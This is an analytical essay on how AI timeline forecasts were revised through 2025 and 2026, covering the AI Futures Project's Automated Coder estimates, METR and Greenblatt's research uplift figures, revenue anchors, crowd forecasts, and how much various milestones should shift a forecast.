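Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimated pace had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. They had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions from the calculation, so the rise doesn't by itself show that progress accelerated. But they kept their least accurate prediction, which was about public awareness of AI, although public awareness has no direct effect on how fast research moves.

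Lifland and Kokotajlo convert the pace of progress into a date by stretching the scenario's timeline. Their dates imply that the scenario reaches Automated Coder about 20 months after its publication in April 2025. At 75% of the scenario's pace, those 20 months become 27, which gives mid-2027, and at 60% they become 33, which gives early 2028. This method assumes that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace. When they allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, the date implied by a 65% pace moved from late 2027 to mid-2028.

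METR's later estimate could change the grade for uplift. METR staff judged that Anthropic was progressing at about 2x in October 2026 and that AI caused roughly 80% of the extra speed. If algorithms supply between half and two-thirds of progress, AI was making algorithmic research 2.2 to 2.6 times as fast. That would put Anthropic slightly ahead of the scenario's figure of 1.9x for the end of 2026, on a measure where the graders had found reality far behind. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3x, the same calculation gives only 1.4x to 1.5x. As of 24 November, the AI Futures Project had published no timelines update since 16 August, so it had not yet regraded the scenario in light of METR's work.

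### Automated Coder as a milestone

The Automated Coder milestone depends on whether a company would, hypothetically, rather give up its software engineers or its coding AI. No company will dismiss its engineers to find out, but outsiders could use surveys to estimate how close a company is. OpenAI has asked its research staff how much of their team they would give up to keep their agents, and a similar question about software engineers would apply the definition almost directly. The answers would be more credible if an outside organisation ran the survey.

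The Automated Coder milestone may also come too late to help with forecasts of a doubling. In a simple version of the AI Futures Project's model, Kokotajlo assumes that AI makes coding 20 times as fast at that point. If coding is half of the work and nothing can substitute for the other half, researchers get 1.9 times as much done, and Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 gives a pace of 1.4x for algorithmic research. If more code can partly replace other work, with an elasticity of one, researchers get 4.5 times as much done and the pace is 2.3x. A company could therefore pass 2x before or after it reaches Automated Coder. The milestone should come much earlier than a speedup of 8x, so it is a better signal for forecasts of that size.

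### Later dates in December 2025

The AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model at the end of 2025. In *AI Futures Model*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) reported that the new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. They used Lifland's assumptions to break down a five-year difference between the two models' forecasts.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
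| Diminishing returns to research, and less help from AI before it fully automates coding | About 2 years |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Experiment compute included as an input | About 1 year |
| Other assumptions, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |

They traced only 0.6 of the five years to the measured performance of new AI models, which had progressed more slowly than expected at the 80% success rate. The old forecasting model had also contained a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime. Someone who had never used that forecasting model would have had little reason to move a forecast by several years.

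Lifland's own forecast changed less than the model's because he had already allowed for mistakes in the model. When the old model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, his median was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate, and he still allows for errors in the new model, but less than before.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) points out that several newspapers exaggerated the change in its authors' forecasts by comparing the old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, its median falls later than its most likely year, even if the forecaster hasn't changed their mind.

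Kokotajlo also listed evidence that would change his forecast. He would move his dates earlier if benchmark trends continued at their current pace or accelerated, or if AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026. He would move them later if revenue only doubled or grew less than that. If reliable data on coding uplift appeared, he would refit the model to them and perhaps rebuild it around them. He also said that he had private information and expected his next revision to be towards earlier dates. A forecaster who expects to revise in a particular direction should normally make part of that revision immediately.

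### Earlier dates in April 2026

Three months later, Kokotajlo's median for Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) mainly cite faster growth in time horizons, based on METR's new task set and results for three new models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They also mention that Anthropic's revenue had grown rapidly and that some company researchers had stood by their own early dates.

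Most of this matches the conditions Kokotajlo set in December. But he also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought Automated Coder required, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a constant doubling time of four months, this change brings the date forward by about six months, or roughly a third of his revision. The effect would be smaller if doublings get faster, as he expects. His December list contained no rule for changing the requirement, and others can't easily check his impression of one model.

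### Uplift and revenue as anchors

The difficulty of choosing that requirement is one reason the August update added two other ways to estimate the date. The first extrapolates coding uplift. It uses uplift minus one, which is zero when AI gives no help, and assumes that this quantity doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2x in August 2026, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x. The quantity then has to grow from 1 to 19, so

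time needed = 5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months,

which gives May 2028.

| Assumption changed | Time needed |
|---|---|
| None | 21 months |
| Present uplift is 1.5x | 26 months |
| Requirement is 32x, as in the full model | 25 months |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 months |
| Doubling time is 7 months | 30 months |

The growth rate of uplift matters more than its level, and the trend in self-reports is more reliable than their level. The uplift reported in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, a doubling time of about two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was above the company's usual trend. But the first figure was the median among 30 heavy users of Claude Code, and the second was a geometric mean, possibly for a different group.

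The later 12x figure from Anthropic's staff allows a rough check of Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time. If reported uplift rose from 4x in March to 12x in October, uplift minus one doubled faster than that, about every 3.7 months. But the 12x figure comes from informal polls, so it should shorten his estimate only slightly.

The full model calculates when AI could do all coding tasks, using the present uplift, its growth rate and a guess about how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. This means no one has to choose the requirement. The model allows growth to speed up as AI improves research, or to slow down if compute grows less.

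For the second anchor, the authors fit a curve relating the leading company's annual revenue to its score on Epoch AI's index. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI will be able to replace a company's engineers when revenue is 30 times today's level. The index would then have to rise by 15 × log₁₀(30), or 22 points, which takes about 18 months at 15 points a year. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect revenue growth to slow, with a median of five- to sevenfold a year. At sixfold growth, revenue would take 23 months to rise 30-fold. The 30-fold level is made up for this example, and the real threshold is also a guess. Revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much compute a company sets aside for customers.

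Both anchors and time horizons gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the assumptions for all three methods and acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift estimates.

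The update also made the dates conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, so a long pause by companies or a government-imposed slowdown would no longer count against the forecast. A forecast of actual dates would need to add time for such delays. Halstead, the third author, thought his model's 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 was overconfident, so he lowered it to 60%.

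### Greenblatt's estimate and METR's

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Greenblatt estimated the increase in labour productivity in spring 2026 at around 1.6x, far below the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported. PulseAugur's *AI R&D sees 1.6x speed-up as engineers integrate tools, adapt workflows* (2026) identifies Greenblatt's own post on the subject as *My picture of the present in AI*, from April. With his constants, a 1.6x increase in labour productivity speeds up algorithmic research to about 1.3x its earlier pace, and 1.2x overall.

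METR's estimate for October is far higher, but the two estimates have different dates and baselines. If AI alone was giving Anthropic an overall pace of 1.8x by October, Greenblatt's constants imply an uplift of about 4.2x. If his April figure is also right, uplift minus one grew more than fivefold in about six months, doubling roughly every two and a half months. Either AI's help grew faster than the AI Futures Project assumes, or one of the estimates was wrong.

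Greenblatt had already become more optimistic about progress in 2026. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he writes that he had expected a somewhat slow year. He changed his view because he came to expect a large increase in training compute and good returns from it, and because his observations of AI on very large software tasks suggested that better supporting software would make models considerably more useful.

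He had also said that a true fourfold serial acceleration from Mythos Preview would bring his date for Automated Coder forward by more than two years. METR's central estimate implies roughly a fourfold uplift, though for newer models. A forecaster who adopted his condition should now bring the date forward, but by less than the full amount, because the low end of METR's range implies an uplift of only about 1.8x.

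### Expert panels and crowds

Revisions by large groups of forecasters are less clear. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in spring 2026, and the median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it arrives this century, at 2050. Under the institute's demanding definition, AGI must outperform nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute also found that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

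An expert who underestimates benchmark scores should raise their forecasts of those scores, but not necessarily change their date for AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* explains that people can expect rapid benchmark gains and still expect AGI late if they think benchmarks measure little of what matters. Forecasters in that comparison instead predicted too much progress for 2025. The same group can also overestimate one measure and underestimate another. According to Lifland and Kokotajlo, participants in a survey about 2025 expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, when the best result was 81%, but underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half.

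On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the crowd's median date for the first "weakly general" AI moved later while benchmark scores were rising. By 26 July 2026, it was 23 August 2028. The crowd may have grown more sceptical, but a date can also slip without bad news. If an event has the same chance of happening every month and the median date is two years away, the median will still be two years away next month, so the date moves one month later, and only a faster slip suggests bad news. The participants also change over time, and a crowd doesn't explain its reasons or say beforehand what would change its forecast.

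The table sorts the main revisions by cause, including the one that Cotra made in early 2026.

| Revision | Main cause | Condition stated in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, December 2025: model three to five years later | Changed model | No, though Lifland had allowed for model errors |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026: about 18 months earlier | New evidence, plus a lower requirement | Yes for the trend, no for the requirement |
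| AI Futures Project, August 2026: slightly earlier | Changed model; the forecast also became conditional | Yes for adding uplift |
| Cotra, early 2026: faster progress | New evidence | Yes, as percentiles for the time horizon |
| Metaculus: later | Unclear | No |

### Forecasters who did not move

Some forecasters have kept the same date for decades. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, since 1999 the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029. Since 2001, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Both based their dates on when computers would match the processing power of the human brain. If hardware improves as expected, that method gives no reason to revise the date.

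But forecasters can revise substantially without changing their stated probability. Suppose Legg originally put 30 of his 50 percentage points on the years before 2026. Once those years had passed without human-level AI, his probability for 2028 would have fallen to 20/70, or about 29%. To stay at 50%, he must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. Forecasters who say nothing has changed their minds may therefore have become more optimistic about the remaining years.

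Other forecasters kept their forecasts unchanged because new results matched what they expected. When a reader asked whether GPT-6 Astra had influenced the August update, one of its authors replied that it hadn't, since the forecasting model already assumes that a more powerful AI will arrive every few months. This may also explain why the experts in METR's 2025 pilot survey barely changed their forecasts.

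People who expect slow progress often point to reliability. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting group that helped write the timeline forecast for AI 2027, had forecast a wait for a superhuman coder about three times as long as its co-authors' forecast. It cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who described the bottleneck as "Actually making it work." OpenAI's data partly support him, because its agents have improved much more at the 50% success rate than at 80%. His reason is also testable, since he would need a new argument to keep the same date if agents became reliable on tasks of several hours.

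Forecasters who share data and a model can still disagree widely. A commenter on the August update noticed that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians had not converged, and Lifland called this "somewhat concerning". In an earlier exchange, the AI Futures Project explained that a year of slow progress could also make a forecaster less certain, because it would spread the remaining probability over more distant years.

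### When milestones and revisions should move a forecast

The ratios below are judgements. They apply to a forecast that research will double in pace, except where the table names an 8x forecast.

| Event | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|
| Outside judges confirm, under rules published beforehand, that AI reached a milestone the forecaster thought about 60% likely | Raise slightly: ratio of about 1.5, so 20% becomes 27% |
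| AI misses that milestone by six months, with no long pause in training | Lower: ratio of about 0.5, so 20% becomes 11% |
| Outsiders confirm Automated Coder at a leading company at least a year before the deadline | Raise an 8x forecast: ratio of about 2, so 20% becomes 33% |
| A company declares that it has met its own milestone, by its own measurements | Raise very slightly: ratio of about 1.2, so 20% becomes 23% |
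| A forecaster with a good record moves by a year or more, for a reason they named in advance and on evidence not yet counted | Raise or lower very slightly: ratio of about 1.2 or 0.8 |
| A new target date, a revision caused by a changed model or definition, or a crowd's date that slips no faster than the calendar | Leave alone |

If a forecaster finds an error in a model, others whose forecasts contain the same error should correct it. The correction can be larger than any change in the table, and they should make it only once.
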